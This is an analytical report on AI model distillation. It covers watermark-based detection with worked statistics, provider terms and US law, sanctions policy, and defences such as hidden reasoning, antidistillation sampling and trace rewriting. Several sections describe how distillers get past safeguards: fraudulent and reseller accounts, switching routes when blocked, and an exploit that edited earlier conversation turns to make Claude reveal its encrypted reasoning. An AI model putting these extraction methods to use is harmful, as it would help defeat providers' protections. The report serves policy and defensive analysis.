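A teacher model's style is harder to remove than its name. For example, the student models that Gudibande and colleagues trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its tendency to use lists. An investigator could measure many such traits, including frequent phrases and the order of steps in a proof, and compare the suspected student with the alleged teacher and several other models.

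The comparison can miss distillation that we know happened. By one measure, Jahan and Sun's medical student model resembled its teacher less after training than before.

It can also find similarity where there was no distillation. Shared web pages could cause this, and so could shared data suppliers. If American data firms sell similar examples to labs in both countries, the labs' models could acquire the same habits without being trained on each other's outputs.

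Shared mistakes are better evidence of distillation than shared correct answers. Two models could easily learn separately that Paris is the capital of France, but if both invent the same court case, one may have learned from the other. A sudden change between versions can also be evidence. Some developers suspected that DeepSeek's May 2025 update to R1 had learned from Gemini. If the update became much more like Gemini while its base model stayed the same, older web text would be a poor explanation for the change.

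Membership tests look for signs that a model trained on a particular answer, rather than for similarities in style. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which most of these tests did little better than chance on large language models. Asking the model to complete the text is also unreliable, because a model can fail to reproduce text it trained on and can produce text it never saw.

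### Tests for training on marked text

Xu and colleagues write that companies lack statistically sound ways to support accusations of distillation, and propose that the owner of the teacher model mark the model's answers in advance.

Before the teacher chooses each token, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine a "green list", a random selection from the vocabulary. The teacher slightly favours tokens on the list. Readers don't notice, but a student trained on enough of these answers picks up part of the same preference. The owner can then give the student $n$ different passages and measure how often its next token is green. If the student never learned from marked text, the expected share is $\gamma$, the fraction of the vocabulary on the list. If the observed share $g$ is higher, the probability of a result at least this high by luck is at most

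$$p = e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}.$$

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the student chooses green tokens 52% of the time. With 1,000 passages, $p$ is 0.45, so the result could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 passages, $p$ is 0.0003. If the student's weights are open, the owner can read the token probabilities directly instead of sampling one token per passage.

Stronger watermarks are easier to detect but make the teacher's answers worse. Xu and colleagues reduced this loss of quality by using a stand-in student to predict which green tokens a real student would learn from most readily. On a set of school mathematics problems, their method lowered $p$ from 0.09 to 0.01 with the teacher equally accurate under both methods. At a threshold of 0.01, a provider that tested 100 models that were not distilled from its own would falsely accuse one on average, or fewer if the bound is conservative,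 so it would want stronger evidence before naming a company.

The formula rules out chance, but the watermarked text could still have entered the training data innocently. Customers post a model's watermarked answers online, and a developer that crawls the web will collect them. A provider could reduce this problem by using a separate key for suspicious accounts. Finding that key's preference in a student model would then be evidence that it was trained on text from those accounts, and the only innocent explanation would be that the text had leaked from them.

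Marking can't help with past disputes unless the provider was already marking its answers at the time. If OpenAI didn't mark its answers in 2024, no test of this kind can show whether R1 learned from them. Such a test would also miss a trailing developer that uses the teacher model only to grade the student model's attempts, as DeepSeek allegedly did with Claude, because the student then trains on its own outputs.

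## What contracts and laws forbid

The US has no general ban on distillation, so even clear proof that a company trained on a rival's answers wouldn't be enough to show that it broke the law. The most explicit prohibitions are in the providers' own contracts, which help only if the provider can enforce them against whoever did the copying.

### What customers agree to

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, business customers may not use Claude to build a competing product, which includes training a competing model. They also may not resell access without approval or help anyone else do these things. Anthropic's consumer terms have a similar ban and also forbid scraping. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid developing models that compete with Google's service and trying to extract or replicate any part of it. Google's ban on competing models was still in force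 in May 2026, according to the *Gemini API Terms of Service* page from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms.

OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 bars customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models. ConductAtlas dates the current version to January 1, 2026, so some details may have changed. The ban still seems to be in place, since The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI prohibited using outputs to create "imitation frontier AI models".

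xAI, which Elon Musk has said partly distilled OpenAI's models, has the strictest rule. Its service now operates as SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. The SpaceXSI *Terms of Service* (2026) prohibit business customers from using Grok's answers to train any AI system, competing or not, unless their order form allows it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (2025 version) | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What customers may not train | Competing models | Competing models | Any AI system |
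| Exceptions | Uses that Anthropic approves | In-house models for sorting data; OpenAI models fine-tuned through its own service | Uses that the order form allows |
| Where disputes go | Arbitration in San Francisco | Arbitration, remotely or in San Francisco | Courts in Wichita County, Texas |
| Most the provider can claim | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, or more for wilful misconduct | 12 months' fees, or more for fraud or wilful misconduct |
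| Lost profits | No | Yes, if the customer broke the use restrictions | Yes, for fraud or wilful misconduct |

(European customers of Anthropic go to arbitration in Dublin.)

These bans cover more than copying answers. A grade or a practice problem is also an output, so OpenAI's wording applies to a trailing developer that uses GPT only to grade its student model's answers. Anthropic's wording depends on the customer's purpose, so it may even cover a rival's engineers who use Claude to write their training software. It is less clear what counts as competing. A public chatbot clearly competes, but a hospital's model for drafting discharge letters might not.

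APIs are made for software to use, so providers can't ban automation altogether. OpenAI's business agreement therefore forbids extracting data except in ways the service permits. Law360's *Is AI Distillation By DeepSeek IP Theft?* (2025) quotes stricter consumer terms, under which users could not "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output".

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also limit use to countries they support. SpaceXSI's agreement instead excludes countries under comprehensive US sanctions and companies on export-control lists. China is not under such sanctions, but Z.AI, one of the six companies in the September advisory, is on an export-control list.

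### Why contract claims are weak

Suspending an account is the easiest remedy, since a provider can usually do it without going to court, but it is also the least lasting. Just Security notes that distillers replaced banned accounts within hours.

Damages might deter more, but Anthropic's own contract limits them. The company can't claim lost profits, and its damages can't exceed the fees a customer paid in the previous 12 months. At the highest estimate of the text involved in the Alibaba campaign, 720 billion tokens, the answers would have cost about $18 million, or $720 for each of the 25,000 accounts. If Anthropic won every case, damages would at most double that cost. If it won one case in ten, the expected cost would rise by at most 10%.

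The cap applies only as far as the law allows. California law governs the contract and generally doesn't let a party limit its liability for its own fraud, so an arbitrator might set the cap aside for accounts with false names. OpenAI and SpaceXSI avoid this argument by writing exceptions into their caps.

A harder problem is finding someone to sue. A contract binds the people who agree to it. If a DeepSeek employee opened an account under an alias, as the House committee alleged in 2025, that employee accepted OpenAI's terms, and a court might hold DeepSeek to them too. When a lab buys access from a proxy reseller, however, the reseller is the customer. The reseller has clearly broken the terms, but it may be a shell company with a false name and no money.

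SpaceXSI's agreement requires customers to impose terms as strict as its own on their users. But under the agreement, SpaceXSI has no direct contract with those users. So if a lab bought access through a reseller and broke the reseller's terms, the right to sue would normally belong to the reseller, which is unlikely to sue its own client.

A provider could instead accuse the lab of inducing the reseller to break its contract, which is itself a tort under California law. The provider would have to show that the lab knew about the contract. That may not be difficult if the lab went to a reseller because the provider had refused to serve it.

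The provider would still have to collect the money. China belongs to the New York Convention, a treaty under which courts normally enforce foreign arbitration awards, but Chinese courts rarely enforce American court judgments. Arbitration is therefore more useful than SpaceXSI's choice of Texas courts, though only against someone bound by the arbitration clause. Alibaba does business in the US and has much more to lose there than DeepSeek.

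The terms are weakest against someone who only receives the answers. Customers generally own their outputs and can post them online, and a developer who downloads them has not agreed to the terms. Some of OpenAI's answers reached Alibaba this way, through Stanford's Alpaca dataset. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers buying other people's conversations harder to stop than direct attacks. A lab that buys conversations from a customer isn't breaking Anthropic's rule against helping others train competing models, though the customer who sells them may be.

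Anthropic has one possible argument against such a buyer. It transfers its rights in Claude's answers only to customers who comply with its terms, so a distiller may never have owned the answers it passed on. This argument works only if Anthropic had rights in the answers to begin with.

### Copyright and trade secrets

The frontier developer probably has no copyright in its model's answers. According to Law360, the US Copyright Office requires a human author and doesn't consider writing a prompt enough. If a customer asks for a function that schedules meeting rooms, nobody owns the copyright in the code that comes back. A person can have rights in an answer that visibly contains their own work, or in their own editing and arrangement of answers, but those rights would belong to the customer, in this case the distiller.

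OpenAI also assigns its customers any rights it has in the answers. It has defended its own training on newspaper articles as fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. If courts accept that defence, a distiller could make much the same argument about OpenAI's answers. According to Law360, patents would probably not help OpenAI either, since it is unlikely to have any that cover outputs alone.

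Trade-secret law fits the method behind a frontier model, which is secret and valuable, better than it fits the model's answers, which the provider sells to almost anyone with a credit card. Hidden reasoning traces are a better candidate than the answers, because providers try to keep them from customers. Federal law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, which would count against a lab that used false accounts. But it also permits reverse engineering, and the lab would argue that asking a product questions and studying its answers is reverse engineering.

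Nobody knows which argument would win. Law360 noted in March 2025 that OpenAI hadn't given specific evidence that DeepSeek had illegally accessed its secret data. The same uncertainty affects the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which allows the president to impose sanctions for stealing trade secrets. For this reason, Just Security advises against starting with that law.

### Computer misuse and export controls

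The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer hadn't violated the Act by looking up a licence plate for money, because he was entitled to use the database. By the same logic, a customer who opens an account honestly and then trains a rival model on the answers has probably breached the contract but not violated the Act.

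A lab that returns under false names after a ban is in a worse legal position. According to Just Security, the hacking law may fit such cases more directly than trade-secret law does. But the US has no extradition treaty with China, so an indictment would mainly stop the accused from travelling. The Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) says the White House considers neither the hacking law nor the federal trade-secrets law adequate against large-scale distillation.

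Export controls restrict what American companies, and foreign companies that handle American technology, may send abroad. They don't require a contract, a copyright or a defendant in court. But they were designed for things like chips, and an ordinary answer about meeting rooms contains no controlled technology. One could argue that sending millions of answers amounts to exporting part of the model. The follower would reply that its own training produced the student's abilities.

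Export controls can more easily punish a distiller than stop the answers from reaching it. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. To add a company, the department needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that it threatens US security or foreign policy, a far lower standard than OpenAI would have to meet to win a lawsuit. A listed distiller would keep the answers it had copied but find it harder to buy the chips needed to train a model on them.

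### A double standard?

Leading labs trained their models on books, articles and websites, often without asking permission, and now forbid others to train on those models' outputs. When Anthropic published its accusations in February 2026, Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) described questions about who ultimately owns the data in AI systems as fraught.

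Just Security replies that the labs in the February reports used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around deliberate restrictions. A developer that reads a public website hasn't lied to gain access. Just Security adds that authors can sue American labs in American courts, while American labs have little hope of legal recourse against a company in China.

Fraud is a separate wrong, and someone else's copyright dispute doesn't excuse it. But this argument supports only some of the restrictions in the providers' terms. It gives no reason to stop a customer that used its own name and paid full price from training on answers it owns. The contrast with American scraping also isn't always clear, since Just Security concedes that the scraping may often have broken websites' terms too.

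Just Security puts more weight on another reply, that the US government has a security interest regardless of who behaved worse. China's military can use what Chinese companies copy, and that would still be true if every American lab had paid for every book it trained on. This is a good reason for the government to act against particular Chinese companies, but it doesn't make the labs' position more consistent.

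### What a ban would cost

Many of the experiments that show what distillation transfers, including safeguards, involved training a student on a closed model's answers. A university that wanted to repeat them with Grok would need permission from xAI, the company whose safeguards it was testing. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat et al., 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and found that the restrictions varied substantially and complicated work for researchers in fields such as security and computational social science.

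The effect on competition could be larger. A startup that can't learn from any leading closed model has to pay people to write training examples or use an open-weight model as its teacher. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so a strict American ban could push American startups toward the companies it was meant to weaken. So far providers have mostly not acted against small developers, but a startup can't safely build a business on the assumption that this will continue.

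何 reports a criticism of the main House bill on distillation, that a law punishing any breach of a provider's terms would make the problem worse. Terms of service are private contracts that differ between companies and can change often. Anthropic, for example, can change its terms with 30 days' notice. If Congress tied sanctions to terms of service, a company could change who was subject to sanctions by editing its terms.

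The critics in 何's report want the bill to cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction of a model's capabilities. They also want explicit protection for open-source development and safety research, and a public summary of the evidence against each company the government names. The narrower bill would still cover the campaigns Anthropic described, but not projects like Alpaca. It would also miss a lab that buys conversations from honest customers, but that gap seems acceptable if it keeps ordinary research out of the bill's reach. Publishing the evidence also seems wise after the dating mistakes in the September advisory.

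### What governments have done

On April 23, 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent federal agencies a memorandum on distillation, known as NSTM-4. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* lists the memorandum's four commitments. The government would tell American AI companies about the tactics and actors involved, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The memorandum does not prohibit distillation. The Next Web points out that it is a policy statement with no sanctions attached.

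Eight days earlier, Representative Bill Huizenga had introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), also called the Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act. The bill would direct the government to identify companies that use "improper query-and-copy techniques" and sanction them through the Commerce Department's blacklist. By late July, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it without objection. It had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it.

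Senators Bill Hagerty (Republican) and Andy Kim (Democrat) have proposed a separate sanctions bill. A milder bipartisan bill followed in October. According to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write guidance on distillation. One sponsor said that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. The NIST bill would help providers defend themselves but wouldn't penalise anyone.

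Any of these proposals could also become law through the annual defence bill, which Congress often uses to pass unrelated measures. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026), the 2027 bill had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee by mid-October. Congress was still working on it in early December.

The Commerce Department can add companies to the Entity List without a new law. But by mid-October, despite two months of speculation, it had not listed any company for distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Hansen was still calling for such listings a month later.

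In the House report of November 20, the Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee recommend sharing threat information and strengthening defences, and separately recommend that the US "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction". They gave this last recommendation about one page, compared with five for the other two. Committee recommendations have no legal force.

### A plan for sanctions

A detailed plan published in Just Security would go further. It would start by adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, with an exception for talks about AI safety. The companies would then find it very hard to get licences for advanced chips, even those that Washington began reviewing case by case for sale to China in January 2026.

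If that failed, the president would declare a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. American cloud companies could then no longer rent computing power to the three labs for training. The government could also freeze the assets of individual researchers and of the resellers that ran the fraudulent accounts. As a last step, it would freeze the labs' assets and threaten foreign cloud companies that kept serving them.

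Each step in the plan is conditional, so a lab could avoid the next one by verifiably ending its campaigns. Verification is difficult because Anthropic can see that known accounts have become inactive, but it can't easily tell whether the lab has stopped or found a better reseller.

The Entity List also has a mixed record. Commerce added Zhipu, now called Z.AI, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. The US agencies accuse it of distilling GPT-5.5 after it was listed. According to the House report, NIST identified a Zhipu model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released up to that point. Listing may have slowed the company, but it evidently did not prevent the alleged distillation or the release of a strong model.

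Just Security acknowledges that companies can evade a listing in several ways. Chinese companies have rented chips through intermediaries, trained in Southeast Asia, and carried data to foreign data centres. Some listed technology companies created new subsidiaries within weeks. The US government extended restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one, but suspended that rule until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China. A separate rule that month tightened limits on remote access to advanced chips.

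### Talks with China

China could stop its own labs from distilling frontier models far more easily than the US can. In Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials showed openness to acting against intellectual-property theft, but this may do little to stop distillation because American law may not treat a model's answers as copyrighted works or trade secrets. If it doesn't, China could punish every proven theft of intellectual property and still leave most distillation alone.

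An agreement on fraudulent accounts and resellers might be easier to reach, because it wouldn't require China to give up a technique that its industrial policy encourages. China would still want concessions in return. The Next Web reported before a planned summit in May that China wanted looser technology controls and the removal of more than 1,000 Chinese firms from American entity lists.

Martindale reported that China warned in September of countermeasures if the US tried to constrain Chinese AI models. American labs sell so little in China that retaliating against them would do limited damage. Just Security identifies rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, as a greater concern because the US has little domestic capacity to separate the heavier ones. Washington may therefore hesitate to punish a distiller even when it is sure of the facts.

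### Which measures reach a follower outside any commitment

The follower that matters most when a leader exercises restraint has signed no pledge and may never have agreed to the leader's terms. The table shows what each measure could do about four kinds of follower.

| Follower | Contract | Hacking law | Entity List or sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| American startup with an honest account | Strong | Weak | None |
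| Chinese lab with false accounts | Some, if the provider can prove who was behind them | Mostly limits staff travel | Strong, with ways around it |
| Chinese lab buying from a reseller | Weak against the lab | Mostly limits staff travel | Strong, with ways around it |
| Developer that downloads published answers | None | None | None, unless it is already on a list |

Contracts work best against companies that domestic law could bind anyway. Sanctions can reach other companies without their consent, because even a lab that has made no commitments needs chips, cloud services and banks. But sanctions come after the copying, and they can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. None of these measures would make a trailing developer add safeguards to its model.

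Hansen argues that the House bill and Entity List action would give the US more time to make its own models safe. How much time depends on whether these measures only stop copying or also slow the follower's own research. In the simple model of catching up, a leader that pauses loses most of its lead in the long run to the follower's own research. Chip restrictions slow both that research and distillation, so they would preserve a pausing leader's advantage better than a ban on copying would, even if everybody obeyed the ban.

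## How providers try to block distillation, and how well it works

Providers try to stop other companies from copying their models, while courts and sanctions mostly act after the copying has happened. Providers can keep distillers out of the service, show customers less of the model's reasoning, or change the model's text so that a student model trained on it learns less or picks up a detectable mark.

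### Keeping distillers out

Anthropic refuses to sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but a regional limit like this works only if the provider knows who its customers are. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that distillers most often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and startups, and that it had tightened identity checks for those programmes.

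Rate limits, which cap how much one account can use the service, do little against a campaign spread over as many accounts as Alibaba's, so providers also run classifiers, programs that look for suspicious patterns in traffic. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for three warning signs: heavy use relative to the price of a subscription, new accounts that run at maximum from the start, and traffic on the scale of a large business. The first sign could expose Chinese companies that buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. But an honest customer who subscribes to finish a project over a weekend could also show the first two signs.

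Quick bans make a campaign more expensive. 许 reports in the Chinese news article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began an attack. If every account lasted two hours and sent 300 requests an hour, a campaign as large as Alibaba's would need 48,000 accounts, about twice as many as Alibaba's used. That is a real obstacle, but a single reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

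Distillers also spread their requests over several providers, cloud platforms and resellers. The US agencies say they switch automatically when one route is blocked. Each provider sees only part of a campaign, so Anthropic shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud companies and the authorities. The White House promised in April to help with this, though Lawfare found the promised actions underwhelming.

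Access controls alone have worked poorly so far. Anthropic described its classifiers, identity checks and information sharing in February, and the largest campaign it has reported began two months later. Better detection may be why Anthropic found that campaign, but 28.8 million exchanges still got through.

### Hiding the reasoning

A provider that can't block every distiller can still limit what distillers see. Anthropic's developer page *Thinking* states that no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. Newer models return no reasoning text by default, but developers can request a summary written by a different model. Several of the newer models may refuse requests to include their internal reasoning in the answer.

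Claude still needs its earlier reasoning to continue a task in a long conversation, so the service gives the customer's software an encrypted copy, which the software sends back with the next message. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* explains that this arrangement had a weakness that let customers get Claude to print the reasoning by editing earlier parts of a conversation.

Anthropic's fix, also called preserved thinking, ties each encrypted block to all the messages, available tools and standing developer instructions that came before it. If any of these has changed, the service rejects the request or, if the developer prefers, answers without the earlier reasoning. The check applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four slightly older models it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation among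 new accounts.

On some models, the encrypted reasoning also works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one. A distiller who loses an account therefore can't continue its saved conversations from a new account with the reasoning intact. Anthropic's technical documentation, *Preserved thinking*, describes a similar barrier between models. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, can't read reasoning from Opus 5 or anything newer, so a distiller can't use the older model's weaker safeguards to expose the newer model's reasoning.

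Anthropic tested how much hiding the reasoning hurts a student on SWE-bench Verified, the test of real software problems. According to 许, a student trained on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, and one trained on summarised reasoning scored 71.8%. Summarising the reasoning therefore lowered the score by 8.6 points, a bigger difference than many of the training methods discussed earlier make. But 71.8% is still well above the 62.2% that SWE-HERO reached by copying an open-weight model. 许 doesn't report how the student scored before training, so we can't tell what share of the benefit the summaries removed.

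### Anthropic's October results

On October 12, 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported "early evidence" that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. The methods include preserved thinking and a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. Accounts that keep trying get stricter usage limits, and since September 24 Anthropic has charged customers for requests blocked by its most accurate safeguards.

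Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" is now 10 to 100 times lower. This is the best result any provider has published, but it covers only reasoning tokens. Distillers can still collect ordinary answers, grades and practice problems. Anthropic also can't count extraction it fails to notice, so a new method that got past the classifier would look like a further success.

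The reasoning traces that a distiller still obtains despite a provider's defenses may be enough to train on. If a campaign of 28.8 million exchanges sought a trace in each one, a 90% reduction would leave about 2.9 million traces and a 99% reduction would leave 288,000. DeepSeek used 800,000 samples to train its distilled models, and the s1 project needed only 1,000 traces. A distiller that chooses its questions well could lose most of its data and still have plenty, although each trace would cost much more to get.

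Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, who would have paid for trillions of tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 output costs $25 per million tokens, so a trillion output tokens would bring in $25 million. Many of the distillers' tokens were probably input, which is cheaper. Anthropic could afford the loss, since it had told investors to expect $10.9 billion of revenue in one quarter. A smaller provider might find it harder to turn away such large customers.

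Anthropic points out that distillers can move to whichever capable model has the weakest protection, and gave this as its reason for publishing its methods and urging others to adopt similar ones. In the simple model of catching up, the follower's speed depends on how fast it distils from all the leaders combined. If one of three comparable providers cuts extraction by 99% and the other two do nothing, followers lose little except what they could learn only from that provider's model.

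### Choosing words that teach badly

Researchers have also tried to make the visible text less useful for training. The best-known method is antidistillation sampling, which Yash Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025. Xu and colleagues restate its mathematics and build a fingerprinting method on it.

Suppose a student trains on a text whose next token is $t$. One small training step changes the student's parameters $\theta$ by $\eta\,\nabla \log q_t$, where $q_t$ is the probability the student gave that token and $\eta$ is a small positive number. Let $L$ be the student's loss on a skill that the provider wants to protect, such as mathematics. The step changes that loss by about

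$$L(\theta + \eta\,\nabla \log q_t) - L(\theta) \approx \eta\,\Delta_t, \qquad \Delta_t = \langle \nabla \log q_t,\ \nabla L \rangle.$$

If $\Delta_t$ is positive, learning this token makes the student slightly worse at mathematics. The provider doesn't know which student will train on its text, so it calculates $\Delta_t$ with a proxy, a small model that stands in for the student. The provider can compute $\nabla L$ in advance because it doesn't depend on the conversation. It then shifts a copy of the proxy slightly in the direction of $\nabla L$, and the tokens that become more likely are the ones that would make the student worse.

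The teacher could simply pick the most harmful token each time, but it would then write nonsense. It needs a compromise between harming the student and writing as it normally would. If $r_t$ is the teacher's normal probability for token $t$, we can write the objective as choosing new probabilities $p_t$ that maximise

$$\lambda \sum_t p_t \Delta_t \;-\; \sum_t p_t \log \frac{p_t}{r_t}.$$

The first term is the expected harm to the student, and the second is a penalty for departing from the teacher's normal writing. The solution is the method's sampling rule,

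$$p_t = \frac{r_t\, e^{\lambda \Delta_t}}{\sum_j r_j\, e^{\lambda \Delta_j}}.$$

$\lambda$ sets how strongly the harm scores shift the probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 70%, "then" 25% and "Tuesday" 5% as the next word, and their harm scores are 0, 1 and 2. The probability of "Tuesday" rises to 21% at $\lambda = 1$ and 52% at $\lambda = 2$. A reader might overlook one stray word, but the teacher also has to continue its own reasoning from that word.

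Hartman and colleagues measured how this affects DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a teacher with 7 billion parameters. They used Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and tested the teacher on competition math problems (MATH) and school math problems (GSM8K).

| Strength $\lambda$ | Teacher's accuracy on MATH | Teacher's accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 54.7% | 88.9% |
| 0.08 | 53.8% | 38.6% |
| 0.11 | 49.2% | 26.5% |
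| 0.14 | 44.0% | 17.5% |
| 0.18 | 40.2% | 11.4% |

The weakest setting barely affected the teacher's accuracy on MATH but cut it by more than half on GSM8K, so a provider would struggle to find one strength that suits every customer. Hartman and colleagues also found long stretches of repetition and judged about 59% of the average trace meaningless. They were promoting a rival method and may not have found the best settings for this one.

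Their own method lets the teacher finish and then deletes sentences from its reasoning, starting with those that express doubt, make plans or check its work. The final answer stays the same, so the teacher's accuracy doesn't change, but the reasoning gets worse. On GSM8K, a model that judged the traces for coherence, fluency and completeness gave the originals an average of 4.89, compared with 4.68 for traces with up to five sentences removed and 1.06 for those with up to thirty removed. Heavy deletion therefore makes the reasoning much less useful to customers who want to check it.

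### Rewriting the reasoning

A second model can also rewrite the finished reasoning so that it still reads well but students trained on it learn less. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, used the same 7-billion-parameter teacher and had OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b do the rewriting. They used an automated search to find a good instruction for the rewriter. A model generated several instructions, and the researchers trained proxy students on the text that each one produced. They then gave the model the resulting drops in student accuracy, and it generated new instructions.

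With the best instruction, student models with 1 to 3 billion parameters scored below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, and the rewriting cut their accuracy by up to 61.3%. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH. Stronger students lost more accuracy than weaker ones, perhaps because they were better at learning the damaged reasoning.

The teacher improved because the rewriter was a much larger model and could correct its mistakes. The provider of a frontier model has no better model to correct it with, and would have to pay for a second model to process every answer. So I expect the damage to students to carry over to commercial services more readily than the benefit to customers.

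Ma and colleagues also tested two kinds of student designed to get around the rewriting, and both did even worse. But they tested only students that learn by copying text. A follower can train its student further with reinforcement learning, and Javaheri and colleagues found that some defences stop working after this.

### Nine defences compared

Jiang reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that defences which alter a model's answers are generally insufficient. This is based on a comparison of nine versions of simpler methods, with Qwen3-14B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B as the student. The comparison included the test of removed reasoning described earlier. The table shows the strongest version of each defence, and the last column gives the teacher's score on the mathematics test after the defence had changed its answers.

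| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Teacher, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78.4% |
| Free paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 72.2% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 60.0% |
| Answers cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 68.2% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 12.6% |

Removing the reasoning from the teacher's output was the only defense that did the student model much harm, and it did so only in mathematics. Adding deliberate errors lowered the teacher's mathematics score by 18 points and the student's by about one, so it hurt honest customers more than the student.

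The teacher's score of 12.6% is puzzling because, in Jiang's procedure, the teacher writes its full solution before the defence removes the reasoning, so the removal shouldn't change the final answer. The filter may often have removed the answer too. If so, the student also trained on damaged data, and 31.4% exaggerates the effect. A commercial provider that hides reasoning after the model has finished shouldn't lose accuracy this way.

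Jiang's results and those of Ma and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Ma and colleagues searched for wording that would harm a student, while Jiang's paraphraser was told to keep the answers correct and no such search was made. Ma and colleagues also used smaller students. Jiang's student was already a capable chat model and may have had little to gain from the teacher, which would leave less for a defence to take away. Harmless rewording therefore seems useless as a defence, but rewriting designed to do damage can work, at least against small students trained on the text unaltered.

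Real distillers are unlikely to be so passive, since they can test what they receive, discard what doesn't help and change their methods when a defence appears. The US agencies report that Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect countermeasures. Published results like these are probably closer to a defence's best case than to what a provider should expect.

### Marking text to detect copying

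Watermarks and fingerprints leave distillation possible but help the provider prove it later. The green-list method described earlier makes a teacher slightly favour a secret selection of tokens, and a student trained on the text picks up the same habit. An ordinary watermark raises every green token equally, including ones that make no sense in context. Xu and colleagues instead raise or lower each token by an amount proportional to

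$$\Delta_t = q_t\,(\mathbb{1}[t \in S] - G), \qquad G = \sum_{j \in S} q_j,$$

where $S$ is the green list, $\mathbb{1}[t \in S]$ is 1 for a green token and 0 otherwise, and $q_t$ is now the proxy's probability for the token. Suppose green tokens have a total probability of 0.7. A green token with a probability of 0.5 then gets a boost of 0.15, while one with a probability of 0.001 gets only 0.0003. The teacher therefore favours green tokens that it might plausibly have used anyway.

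This method lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 at equal teacher accuracy. The p-value is an upper limit on the chance that a student that never trained on the marked text would favour green tokens so strongly. The teacher, again DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, answered 7,473 problems from GSM8K, and the students were Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The method also did better than the ordinary watermark on conversation and programming.

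A provider would want to mark only suspicious traffic, so a distiller's training data would usually mix marked and unmarked text. When Xu and colleagues tested such mixtures, the evidence of distillation weakened as the marked share fell. Their test used a strong setting that cut the share of problems the teacher solved from about 89% to 52%. A mark that strong would be hard to hide from customers.

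Ma and colleagues instead use a rewriter that adds an arbitrary association between two terms to 10% of the traces. The provider later checks whether a suspected student has learned it. With five questions, the test identified a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model every time, but a distilled 3-billion-parameter one only 55% of the time. With 20 questions, it identified the smaller model 99% of the time. An older method based on synonyms also caught nearly every distilled student, but it wrongly flagged other models in 76% to 80% of trials with five questions, so it is too unreliable to use as evidence.

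The new test produced no false alarms in 100 trials with five questions. That is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, and a provider would want more certainty before publicly accusing a rival.

### Honest customers among the suspects

Even a very accurate detector of suspicious accounts can flag many honest users when distillers are rare. Suppose a provider has 20 million accounts, 20,000 of which belong to distillers, and its detector catches 95% of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 19,000 distiller accounts and about 20,000 honest ones.

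| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Distillers | 20,000 | 19,000 |
| Honest customers | 19,980,000 | 19,980 |

More than half of the flagged accounts belong to honest customers. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of honest accounts, that share would be 91%.

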